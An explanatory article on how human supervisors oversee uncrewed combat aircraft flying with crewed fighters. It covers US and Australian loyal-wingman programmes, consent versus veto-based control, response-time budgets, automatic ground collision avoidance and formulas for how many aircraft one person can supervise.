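# Balancing autonomy and human supervision when crewed and uncrewed aircraft fly together

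## Crewed-uncrewed air teams and what it means to supervise them

Crewed-uncrewed teaming means that piloted and uncrewed aircraft work on one mission, with humans directing the uncrewed ones. Older sources call this "manned-unmanned teaming", and journalists often call the uncrewed partner a "loyal wingman". The US Air Force calls an uncrewed jet built to fly with crewed fighters a collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, gave an early definition in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022). She described CCAs as semi-autonomous aircraft that run on a mix of conventional software and machine-learning algorithms and still need human input to carry out a mission.

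Air forces want uncrewed aircraft mainly so they can field more aircraft. Modern fighters cost so much that few countries can afford to lose many, and an uncrewed aircraft can go where a commander would hesitate to send a pilot. AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* reports that Troy Meink, the Secretary of the US Air Force, expects a simpler class of uncrewed aircraft to cost half as much as a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) and a tenth as much as a fifth-generation fighter. By those figures, a CCA would cost about a fifth as much as the fighter it accompanies.

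The supervisor is the human responsible for the uncrewed aircraft. Whoever designs or approves a team has to settle which decisions the supervisor makes and which the aircraft may make alone, given that the supervisor will often be busy with something else.

### Who supervises, and from where

The US Air Force thinks first of fighter pilots as the supervisors of uncrewed aircraft. The pilot flies near the uncrewed aircraft, can often reach them over a direct radio link and sees the fight as it develops, but also has to fly a fighter and avoid the enemy. A helicopter crew usually has two people, so one can fly while the other works with the drone. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard, defines five levels for how much that second person may do. At level 1, the crew receives the drone's pictures through another station. At level 2, it receives them directly, and at level 3 it also steers the camera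 or other payload. Level 4 adds control of the aircraft in flight, and level 5 adds launch and recovery.

A ground operator has larger screens, colleagues to share the work, and safety from attack, but depends on a longer and more fragile link. The operator need not be at a fixed base. The US Air Force tried out portable ground control stations for its CCAs in August 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Anduril a F-22 Raptor*. An airborne battle manager works in the cabin of a radar aircraft, with a wide view of the airspace and no aircraft to fly. One mission may involve several of these supervisors. In a typical sortie of Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a ground operator oversees take-off and then hands control to the crew of a fighter or a radar aircraft.

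An Australian test on 8 December 2025 suggests how little the supervisor may have to do. An MQ-28, an F/A-18F Super Hornet and an E-7 Wedgetail radar aircraft took off from different places. The Super Hornet's crew found and tracked a target drone, the three aircraft shared the data, and the MQ-28 adjusted its course to intercept. An operator aboard the E-7 then authorised the shot, and the MQ-28's missile destroyed the target. Colin Miller of Boeing, which makes the MQ-28, said the operator gave four major commands in all: take off, fly a combat air patrol, commit to the interception, and arm and fire.

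Supervising a crewed-uncrewed team differs from remote piloting. An MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, takes a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground to manage one aircraft, so they still have the workload of a crew. In a crewed-uncrewed team, the supervisor uses task-based guidance, giving an aircraft a task ("patrol here", "photograph that road") and leaving it to work out the route and manoeuvres. One person can then, in principle, direct several aircraft, and a short break in the radio link need not stop the mission. The drawback is that the supervisor no longer moves the controls, and so doesn't automatically know why an aircraft is where it is.

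The level of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does before a human must act, can differ from task to task within one flight. The MQ-28, for example, worked out its own interception course but still needed a human's clearance to fire.

### The programmes at the end of 2026

The United States has two uncrewed fighter designs in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. The prototypes, whose designations add a Y (as in YFQ-44A), first flew in August and October 2025, respectively. In June 2026 the Air Force gave both companies production contracts, four months early, and picked six firms to compete for the software that will fly the missions, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. Buying the software separately from the airframe matters for supervision because an update could change how an aircraft behaves without changing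 how it looks to the pilot flying beside it.

In June the Air Force spoke of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. On 14 September Meink announced a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032 and an eventual fleet of about 1,000. He added that the goal depends on more resources from Congress and industry, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to begin buying CCAs in fiscal 2027, but when that fiscal year began in October, Congress had passed only a stopgap law running to 11 December, as MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* noted. The 2032 figure is therefore best read as an ambition. (The 1,000 in MeriTalk's headline combines the 500 CCAs with 500 of the cheaper aircraft, and is separate from the eventual fleet of about 1,000.)

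Testing has gone faster than is usual for combat aircraft, but with at least one serious setback. Tests of the General Atomics prototype paused in 2026 after one crashed, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026). Both designs have since launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). The Fury fired at a simulated target in July, and the Vengeance fired at a digital target from an internal weapons bay in November. In December the Air Force sent two of each to Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida. Before the exercise, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit experiments with the aircraft, called it their first real trial within a large force, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise*.

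Progress elsewhere is more uneven. Australia's MQ-28, which first flew in 2021, is in flight testing and production, and the Royal Australian Air Force plans to have it operational in 2028. General Atomics has announced plans to build variants of its aircraft in Germany (Indian Defense News). China paraded four new uncrewed designs of the loyal-wingman type in Beijing in September 2025, and Chinese media have shown a concept of a two-seat J-20 fighter directing uncrewed jets.

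### The October 2026 flight

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, directed one uncrewed YFQ-44A in flight. It was the first time an F-22 had controlled a CCA, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The pilot sent the YFQ-44A high-level tactical commands but did not steer it. Its onboard software turned the commands into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time, as ExecutiveGov reported from the Air Force's announcement.

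Two earlier flights had used General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone, as a stand-in for a CCA. On 17 October 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 over Nevada from a tablet in the cockpit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. In February 2026, another F-22 pilot, over California, used a new cockpit interface to order an MQ-20 to fly combat air patrols and respond to simulated threats, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force*. In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew beside both CCA prototypes without controlling them. In the October flight that followed, the pilot commanded an aircraft that the Air Force intends to field.

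It is hard to tell how much more the flight added. As Airforce Technology pointed out, the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or any details of the software, so nobody outside the programme can judge how much help the YFQ-44A needed or how much of the pilot's attention it took. The flight is good evidence that one pilot can give tasks to one aircraft, but weak evidence about one pilot supervising several, although proposals have run from three to eight per fighter.

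Later that month, on 26 October, several CCAs flew in formation and practised air-combat tactics using software from Shield AI. The company did not say how many aircraft took part or which design they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time*. Such coordination could reduce a supervisor's workload by letting them direct the group instead of each aircraft, but it also hides more of the decisions from them.

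### Consent, exception, workload and situation awareness

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it. In the Australian missile shot, for example, the MQ-28 would not have fired if the operator in the E-7 had stayed silent. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a human vetoes the action in time. For example, an uncrewed aircraft's software might display a new route around a thunderstorm with a 20-second countdown, then fly that route if the pilot does nothing. If a distracted supervisor fails to respond, the action goes ahead only under management by exception.

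Military writers often instead distinguish between a human "in the loop", who approves every action, and a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* put the 2025 flight with the MQ-20 in the second group. Being on the loop only partly matches management by exception. A pilot who can call an aircraft back after it has turned is on the loop, but had no veto over the turn itself. This hardly matters for a detour around a cloud, but the power to intervene afterwards is useless when an action can't be undone. A designer therefore needs to specify when the human learns of the action as well as whether the human may stop it.

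Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that their current tasks take up. Penney's example is the F-4, a 1960s American fighter. Its engineers feared that one pilot could not manoeuvre the aircraft, manage the radar, read the instruments and work the switches for a radar-guided missile all at once, so they added a second cockpit for someone to run the sensors and weapons. Better processing and cockpit design then reduced the workload, and the F-4's successor, the F-15, returned to one seat. China could likewise assign the drones to a second crew member in its two-seat J-20, but the F-22 has only one seat, so the Americans must rely on software and the interface to limit the pilot's workload.

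That work is unfinished. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that he wanted users to face fairly simple decisions even in a very complex battle. He was describing a requirement and offered no measurements, but an official responsible for buying these aircraft has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

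Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a pilot might see on the display that one of the uncrewed aircraft has turned north, understand that it is avoiding a radar, and foresee that the detour will leave a road unwatched in five minutes. A supervisor has to find out most of this, whereas someone who had flown the turn by hand would already know it. Penney warned that pilots who do not understand how the software selects actions will be unable to anticipate those actions.

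The central conflict is between control and workload. Every approval, check or question takes the supervisor's attention and delays the aircraft. Removing these steps reduces the supervisor's workload, but errors go uncorrected, and the supervisor may lose the awareness needed to notice them. Penney lists assured control over the aircraft and a manageable workload for humans as two of her five imperatives. Both are reasonable, but much of what a designer might do to assure control makes the workload harder to manage.

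### One pilot and four aircraft on reconnaissance

An example makes the conflict easier to handle. All its details and numbers are inventions for illustration and describe no real aircraft or plan.

A pilot in a single-seat fighter has 40 minutes to find mobile missile launchers in a defended area measuring 60 by 40 kilometres. The fighter circles 80 kilometres west of the area, outside the range of the only missile battery on the map, while four uncrewed aircraft search. An operator in a control centre 400 kilometres further back launched the four and can take over any of them if the pilot asks.

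| Aircraft | Position | Carries | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northern half of the area | Daylight and infrared cameras | Identify vehicles |
| 2 | Southern half of the area | Imaging radar that works through cloud | Find vehicles and pass their positions to Aircraft 1 |
| 3 | High above the western edge | Receivers that detect and locate radars | Warn the team of air defences |
| 4 | Between the fighter and the area | Radio relay and two air-to-surface missiles | Carry the team's messages; strike only if a human authorises it |

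Suppose the pilot must approve every change of route or task. Each uncrewed aircraft sends a request every two minutes on average, and the pilot takes 15 seconds to read it, think and answer. Four aircraft then take up 60 seconds out of every 120, which leaves only half of the pilot's time for the fighter itself. Requests also tend to come together, so the pilot is sometimes busier than this average. When an unknown radar switches on, all four aircraft may need new routes at once, and the last request waits 45 seconds before the pilot begins to read it.

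Now suppose the team uses management by exception, with a veto period of 20 seconds. If the pilot spends three seconds on each notice, the load drops to 12 seconds in every 120, a tenth of the pilot's time. But a proper judgement still takes 15 seconds. If four notices arrive together, the pilot can judge only one before the period ends, and the other three changes go ahead without a proper check. Most will probably be harmless, but the pilot cannot know beforehand which one is not.

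Several things can go wrong over the defended area, and they call for different amounts of supervision. The unknown radar may belong to a missile battery close to Aircraft 2, in which case the aircraft could be lost while waiting for approval. Aircraft 1's software may mistake a fuel lorry for a missile launcher. A person looking at the picture might catch this error, which would become very serious if anyone then used the missiles. Aircraft 4 may fail or be jammed. The other three would then lose communication with their supervisor, known as a lost link, and would have to continue, wait or go home on instructions they already had.

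Jamming of satellite navigation could also shift Aircraft 2's estimate of its own position by two kilometres while the cockpit display shows nothing unusual. The aircraft would then report every vehicle in the wrong place, and no request for approval would alert the pilot to the error. Or an enemy fighter may turn towards the pilot, who will then have no attention to spare for any of the four aircraft for the next few minutes.

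## Checking whether a human can respond in time

A supervisor may have the authority to approve an action but not enough time to do so. The time budget checks for this by comparing the time before the action becomes useless with the time needed for sensing, communication, human decision and execution. Requiring human approval makes sense only if the available time is longer.

### One request, then two at once

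For anything that is getting closer, such as an enemy fighter or a missile, the time available is a simple division:

time available = (detection range − range at which the action becomes useless) ÷ closing speed

The time needed is a sum:

time needed = sensing + link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + input + execution

Sensing lasts until the aircraft's software has a detection good enough to report. Link delay is the time it takes to send the message to the supervisor and the answer back. Noticing lasts until the supervisor looks at the request, and understanding lasts until the supervisor knows what is happening and what the aircraft proposes to do. After deciding, the supervisor gives the input by pressing a button or speaking a command. Execution lasts until the manoeuvre has had its effect.

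In the reconnaissance example (its numbers are again invented), an enemy fighter flies towards Aircraft 3, which carries the receivers that warn the team of air defences. The receivers pick up the fighter's radar at 60 kilometres. Once the fighter is within 20 kilometres, turning away no longer saves Aircraft 3. The two aircraft close at 0.8 kilometres per second, so the time available is (60 − 20) ÷ 0.8 = 50 seconds. Aircraft 3 requests permission to leave its station. The pilot has to approve, because the other three aircraft would lose their warning.

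| Step | Seconds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 5 | 5 |
| Link delay, both ways | 2 | 7 |
| Noticing | 4 | 11 |
| Understanding | 10 | 21 |
| Deciding | 5 | 26 |
| Input | 3 | 29 |
| Execution | 6 | 35 |

The request fits within the available time, with 15 seconds to spare. The pilot accounts for 22 seconds of the total, from noticing the request to entering a response. This is longer than the 15 seconds allowed earlier for a routine route change because the pilot has to switch from another task and weigh the risk to Aircraft 3 against losing its warnings.

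Now suppose the fighter also threatens Aircraft 1, whose request reaches the cockpit at the same moment and has the same 50 seconds. This request waits 22 seconds while the pilot deals with Aircraft 3, which raises the time needed to 57 seconds, 7 too many. Each further simultaneous request adds another 22 seconds, so a fourth would need 101 seconds. For this reason, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) argues that any estimate of how many aircraft one person can control must model the sources of waiting. It warns that waiting alone could lead to a system failure.

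Several changes could let the pilot answer Aircraft 1's request in time. Detecting the fighter at 66 kilometres instead of 60 would give the pilot 57.5 seconds, which is barely enough. A display that showed both requests as one problem with one cause might work better, because the pilot would not have to notice and understand the same fighter twice. This could save up to 14 seconds and bring the total response time down to 43 seconds.

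Even a single request fails if the pilot takes 30 seconds to understand the situation instead of 10, because the total becomes 55 seconds. A designer who plans around average times will accept a rule that fails whenever the pilot is slower than usual, which is likely under attack. It is safer to plan around a slow response, such as the time within which pilots answer 95% of requests.

### How long people take

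Civil aviation offers a starting point for estimating the human terms. When two airliners are on course to collide, a warning system tells the pilots to climb or descend, 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a contractor's study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that official guidance assumes the pilot reacts within 5 seconds. The example above allows 22 seconds for the same terms. But the pilot only has to follow the manoeuvre given by the alarm, which is a different kind of task from judging whether an uncrewed aircraft should leave its post.

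The same study reports how US Air Force test crews rate the risk of dives towards the ground by the time left to start a recovery. More than 8 seconds is routine. The risk rises noticeably below 4 seconds and is high below 2.5. Under 1.5 seconds, the crews require a well-tested automatic recovery system. These figures apply to attentive specialists who expect the danger, and LeClair and colleagues point out that nobody has statistically validated the associated crash probabilities. For a disoriented civilian pilot, they considered it acceptable for automation to step in with 4 to 10 seconds left.

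A few seconds is a realistic figure for a drilled reaction to an expected alarm, but it would be a mistake to budget the same time for a decision that needs thought. How long a pilot takes to understand a request and decide depends on the request, the display and whatever else the pilot is doing, so a designer has to measure that time in a simulator, with pilots who are also busy flying. The designer also has to measure link delay by testing the actual radio.

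### Approval, veto or a rule made beforehand

A well-judged veto takes as long as an approval, even though it looks quicker. In both cases, the supervisor must notice the proposal, understand it, decide and respond.

A veto saves time only if the supervisor checks just for obvious mistakes. If that check takes 3 seconds instead of the 15 needed to understand and decide, the total falls from 35 seconds to 23. If the aircraft acts on a rule that a human set in advance, only sensing and execution remain, and the total is 11 seconds.

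Based on these totals, the pilot can give consent when there are at least 35 seconds, plus any waiting time. Between 23 and 35 seconds, there is time only for a veto. Below 23 seconds, people must decide beforehand. Below 11 seconds, even the software is too slow, so the team has to avoid getting into the situation.

| Decision in the example | Time available | Human's part |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a suspected launcher that will stay parked for ten minutes | 600 s | Consent |
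| Move Aircraft 3 away from the fighter | 50 s | Consent, if no other request is waiting |
| Turn Aircraft 2 away from a missile battery that switches on 32 km ahead and can reach 25 km, at 0.25 km/s | 28 s | Veto |
| Evade a missile detected at 18 km, if evasion is useless within 4 km and the missile closes at 1 km/s | 14 s | A rule set before the flight |

The deadline for the suspected launcher comes from its expected departure, since nothing is closing on anything. The comparison works in the same way.

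The table gives the most human involvement that the available time allows, which may be more or less than is wise. A detour with ten minutes to spare may not need a human's attention. A shortage of time doesn't by itself justify a rule that lets an aircraft fire a weapon unless someone objects, because the team can also let the chance pass. Who may authorise a weapon also depends on law and command. A decision's place in the table can change during a flight. When two requests overlap, there may no longer be time for a human to consent to Aircraft 3's move, so the designer has to specify what the aircraft does when no answer comes.

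### Experiments with consent and exception

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, with people controlling up to four simulated uncrewed aircraft. Management by consent produced the highest performance scores, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust, according to a 2007 review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*.

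The advantage may not be robust. The review cites a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and others as further support for consent, but Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that the follow-up found no difference. They also object that the experiments set a single level of automation for every task, from flying the aircraft to managing the mission, so it is hard to tell which task benefited from a human's approval.

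Their own experiment varied only the automation of the mission schedule. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences in two 30-minute sessions. One session contained 7 unexpected events, such as new threats or cancelled targets, and the other contained 13. Each participant had one of four aids: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within a notice period of up to 30 seconds.

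All four groups coped when there were few surprises. When there were many, the group that received recommendations, which was the closest of the four to management by consent, scored worst. The software highlighted periods that might become too busy and suggested moving an attack to another time. Under pressure, participants worried about distant and uncertain bottlenecks and made more work for themselves by repeatedly requesting delays. This result is evidence against that particular aid, but weaker evidence against management by consent, since a plain request to approve or refuse would not have prompted the same behaviour.

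The group with the veto scored about as well as those with the simpler aids. Its members seemed to understand current events better because they had less to do, but they attacked more wrong targets than the people with the timeline or the recommendations. Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias here, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The evidence is thin, because each aid had only three users, there were only eight attacks on wrong targets in the whole experiment, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Even so, Cummings and Mitchell sensibly advise that management by exception may suit reconnaissance but not the release of weapons.

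A time budget can underestimate how long an operator takes to notice a problem. The example above allows 4 seconds for noticing, but one participant, overloaded by trying to manage all four aircraft at once, left one circling for nearly five minutes before he realised that it had stopped carrying out its mission.

Real crews have had even less time than the participants in this experiment. In the Iraq war, Patriot air-defence batteries operated under management by exception, which gave crews about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. The batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues attribute the failure to veto partly to automation bias, but they also describe confusing and often incorrect displays and crews who lacked training on a very complex system. Crews who could not tell from the screen what they were looking at could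 make little use of the 15 seconds.

Management by consent can fail in a similar way. The review describes an experiment by Dunlap in which uncrewed combat aircraft proposed plans and the operator accepted or rejected them. Because the proposals were usually right, operators came to accept them automatically, and they destroyed more objects that were not targets as automation increased. Requiring approval helps prevent such errors only if the supervisor has time to judge each proposal and does so.

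The review also found that operators managed four or five vehicles when they had to approve mission decisions and had some help with navigation, and eight to twelve with management by exception or fuller automation. The highest figure, twelve, comes from a study of Tomahawk missiles that flew and navigated entirely on their own while, by the reviewers' classification, a human still approved the mission-level decisions. The reviewers assigned these levels of automation after the fact, to studies that differed in many other ways, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that automating navigation accounts for much of the increase, and that a team can still require human consent for the few decisions that deserve it.

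### A safety system that does not wait for the pilot

Fighters already carry an automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, that takes control without the pilot's approval when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and then returns control. Three-quarters of F-16 fatalities come from flying an intact aircraft into the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

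The pilots in these accidents are often unable to react. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain and make a pilot faint, and a pilot at night or in cloud may lose all sense of which way is up. Noticing or understanding the danger then takes longer than the aircraft has left. Earlier systems only gave warnings. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that a warning does nothing for an unconscious pilot, and that a conscious one may misread it or fly the wrong manoeuvre. Warnings also came too often, and Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) observed in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to ignore them.

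Auto GCAS determines when to act by repeatedly calculating an escape, as Skoog (2009) describes in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The software estimates the aircraft's position and motion, scans a digital terrain map along the expected path, and reduces the map to a side view that keeps the highest point at each distance. It then predicts the path of a recovery consisting of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and a climb. The system does not intervene while that path clears the terrain, allowing for errors in the map and the prediction. It commands the recovery at the last moment when the escape would still work. A separate data check is meant to stop the system from acting on faulty information.

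The test team measured the danger in time rather than height. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, 300 metres above flat ground, would hit the ground in less than 2 seconds in a 45-degree dive, but in about 17 seconds in a 4-degree descent. A fixed height limit would be far too late for the dive or far too early for the descent. The first test runs left at least 4 seconds of reaction time. For selected runs that recreated accidents, the team then cut the margin to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable.

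The designers put their aims in an unusual order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Pilots can switch the system off, so it would save nobody if it kept interrupting low-level attacks. To find out what pilots would tolerate, the team had them fly towards terrain in various conditions, pull up when they reached their own comfort threshold, and rate their anxiety at that moment. The results defined what Lyons and colleagues call a nuisance budget, the interval in which the system has to act. It begins when a takeover stops being a nuisance and ends when the hardest possible pull-up would just clear the ground. A hard pull-up helps because a gentler one would have to start sooner, when a healthy pilot might still have the situation under control.

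According to Aviation Today (2018), this timing is based on the idea that a conscious, oriented pilot would already have reacted. A lack of reaction is therefore evidence that the pilot needs help. However, the nuisance problem remains for designers of new systems. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) judged that research had still not addressed it sufficiently.

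The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and the F-35 in 2019. In January 2020 an F-16 pilot lost consciousness over Nevada, and the software took over at about 2,600 feet. Another F-16 pilot fainted there in July and also survived, Popular Science reported. The number of saves varies by date and source. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while manufacturer Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. The F-22 uses a different version, for which the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

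The disagreement is understandable, since counting a save means judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. A count of saves also gives no failure rate, so it can't confirm the laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Even so, when the pilot of a diving aircraft is unconscious, there is little doubt that it would otherwise have crashed, and the record is strong evidence that a machine should make this decision.

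LeClair and colleagues propose certifying an automatic ground-avoidance system if it would hit the ground less often than an average pilot in the same position. If one pilot in a thousand would crash from that point, the system would have to crash less than once in a thousand times. Regulators would normally reject such a failure rate for equipment that can cause a fatal crash, but it is tolerable here because the aircraft is already in mortal danger when the system acts. LeClair and colleagues warn that this reasoning does not generally apply to autonomous systems. An uncrewed aircraft that chooses a target, for example, may create a danger where there was none.

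### Does faster warfare require full autonomy?

Dudek and Schulte write in *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* that air combat can change within minutes or even seconds, and that a pilot who guides several uncrewed aircraft while flying a fighter will be under great time pressure. They expect decision aids and automated execution to increase this pressure. A common argument is that, as sensors, missiles and software keep shortening the time for decisions, every air force will have to remove humans from its decisions or lose to a faster opponent that has. But Dudek and Schulte doubt whether a pilot who hands over authority to gain speed remains in meaningful control.

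The time budget gives the argument some support. In the example, the pilot and the radio link account for 24 of the 35 seconds. Removing them cuts the time to 11 seconds, and a better cockpit display is unlikely to save as much. Needing human approval is a serious handicap when two sides are racing to do the same thing first.

Most decisions on a mission are not that urgent, though. In the table, there is more than forty times as long to decide about the suspected launcher as about the incoming missile. Having a machine decide about the launcher in 11 seconds would gain little even if the decision was right. For the most urgent decisions, such as evading a missile or avoiding the ground, people can also say in advance what the aircraft should do. Full autonomy would also hand over the slower decisions, which the need for speed does not justify.

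Many of the decisions in between can be made earlier, when the pilot is less busy. In Dudek and Schulte's scheme, a pilot assigns a task by specifying an action, a target and, where needed, success criteria and constraints. The pilot could add a condition to Aircraft 3's task that it leave the station if an enemy fighter comes within 60 kilometres. The aircraft then needs 11 seconds instead of 35, and giving Aircraft 1 the same condition removes the queue. A human still makes the decision, but before the fighter appears. The software also checks a new task for plausibility and describes its planned actions before carrying them out, so the pilot can correct a misunderstanding in time.

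The drawback of deciding early is that the pilot has to judge a situation that hasn't happened yet. An enemy who guessed the condition could send a fighter towards Aircraft 3 just to drive it away, then switch on a missile battery that nobody was watching for. A pilot deciding at the time might have recognised the trick. Conditions work best where the right response hardly depends on the circumstances, which is why they suit ground avoidance.

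That leaves decisions that are urgent, grave and hard to settle in advance, above all whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, as the Patriot crews had to decide. The argument from speed is strong here, and rearranging the time budget doesn't remove the problem. The choice then depends on which mistake would be worse. If the threat is to an uncrewed aircraft, waiting for a human may mean losing a machine that the air force bought partly because it could accept the loss, while firing too soon may kill a friendly crew. If the threat is to the piloted fighter, waiting may kill the pilot, and the case for letting the machine fire is much stronger. Even then, the argument supports only a single defensive action under conditions that people have set, not full autonomy.

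## Estimating how many aircraft one person can supervise

A time budget tests one decision at a time. An air force that wants to send several uncrewed aircraft with each fighter also needs to know how many one person can supervise for a whole mission. Researchers call this estimate fan-out and first developed it for ground robots.

### The basic formula

Fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long the supervisor can leave an aircraft alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor then needs to restore acceptable performance, including working out what is wrong.

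Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and the person is busy with it for IT. The share is therefore IT ÷ (NT + IT). Fan-out (FO) is the number of such shares that fit into all of the person's time:

FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose each aircraft in the reconnaissance example can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. (These numbers, like the rest of the example, are invented.) The supervisor spends 15 of those seconds answering a request, as before, and 5 checking that the aircraft has understood. Fan-out is then 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7. A supervisor with no other duties could give seven aircraft 20 seconds each and get back to the first just as it needed attention again.

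An operator supervising seven aircraft would be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy per cent of seven is 4.9, so four aircraft would be a safer number, even for someone sitting at a desk.

The formula also shows why remote piloting takes so many people. A pilot who steers by hand can hardly look away, so neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to one.

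A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer could lengthen it just by slowing the robot down. A robot might also work alone for longer but need such elaborate instructions that writing them uses up the time saved. Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking, which nobody can see. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could operate, then used the formula to calculate interaction effort.

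### Adding the time aircraft spend waiting

The basic formula describes a supervisor who responds the moment an aircraft needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that aircraft spend waiting (WT), either because the supervisor is busy with another aircraft or because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each aircraft in the example waits 20 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 7 to 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

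The added waiting-time term is a rough penalty. While one aircraft waits in a queue, the supervisor is dealing with another, and the formula has already counted that time as interaction. Waiting time also depends on the number of aircraft, which the formula is meant to find. If a designer measures a 20-second wait with four aircraft, they can't infer much about the wait with seven. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

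In their experiment with the four decision aids, described earlier, they measured average waits of 82 seconds for interaction, 35 seconds for queuing and 264 seconds for lost situation awareness, when an aircraft needed attention and the participant had not realised it. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions matter more than the seconds. Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting when there were few surprises and 72% when there were many.

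Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid, with the smallest reduction for the group with the veto. These percentages are imprecise because each aid was tested with only three people. But unnoticed problems took up so much more time than queues that a display that makes a stranded aircraft obvious may help more than one that shortens each command.

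### A supervisor who is also flying

A fighter pilot can't give the uncrewed aircraft full attention. If flying, navigating and watching for threats leave 40% of the pilot's attention to spare, an interaction that needs 20 seconds of full attention takes 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 seconds. With the same 20-second waits, fan-out is 120 ÷ (50 + 20) + 1, or about 2.7.

The pilot in the example could therefore supervise two of the four aircraft, and perhaps a third when little else was happening. Even this may be optimistic, because longer interactions also lengthen the queues. If the average wait grew to 50 seconds as well, fan-out would be 2.2.

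### What the formula leaves out

The average wait is 20 seconds, but an aircraft can wait much longer when several requests arrive together. If all four aircraft need the pilot at once and each request takes 50 seconds, the last aircraft waits 150 seconds.

An average also hides differences between aircraft. Suppose the four can work alone for 30, 60, 120 and 270 seconds because Aircraft 1 sends constant queries about vehicles while Aircraft 4 mostly relays messages. The average is still 120 seconds. Four identical aircraft that could each work alone for 120 seconds would take up 57% of an operator's time, but these four would take up 86%, since Aircraft 1 alone needs 40%. Adding up each aircraft's share of the operator's time therefore gives a better estimate for a mixed team.

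The formula fails in an emergency. When an enemy fighter attacks, the pilot may have no attention to spare, so interaction time is effectively infinite. The formula then gives a fan-out of one, but the right answer is zero. A single number for the whole mission can't describe a pilot who has time for four aircraft one minute and none the next. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) adapted fan-out into a model that changes over time for this kind of problem.

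Switching between aircraft also takes time, because the supervisor has to remember what the next aircraft was doing before making any decision about it. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, because their software recorded when a participant selected an aircraft but not when the participant had understood its situation. A designer who measures interaction time with only one aircraft will miss most of the switching time. If switching added 10 seconds of full attention in the example, the pilot's fan-out would drop from 2.7 to 2.3.

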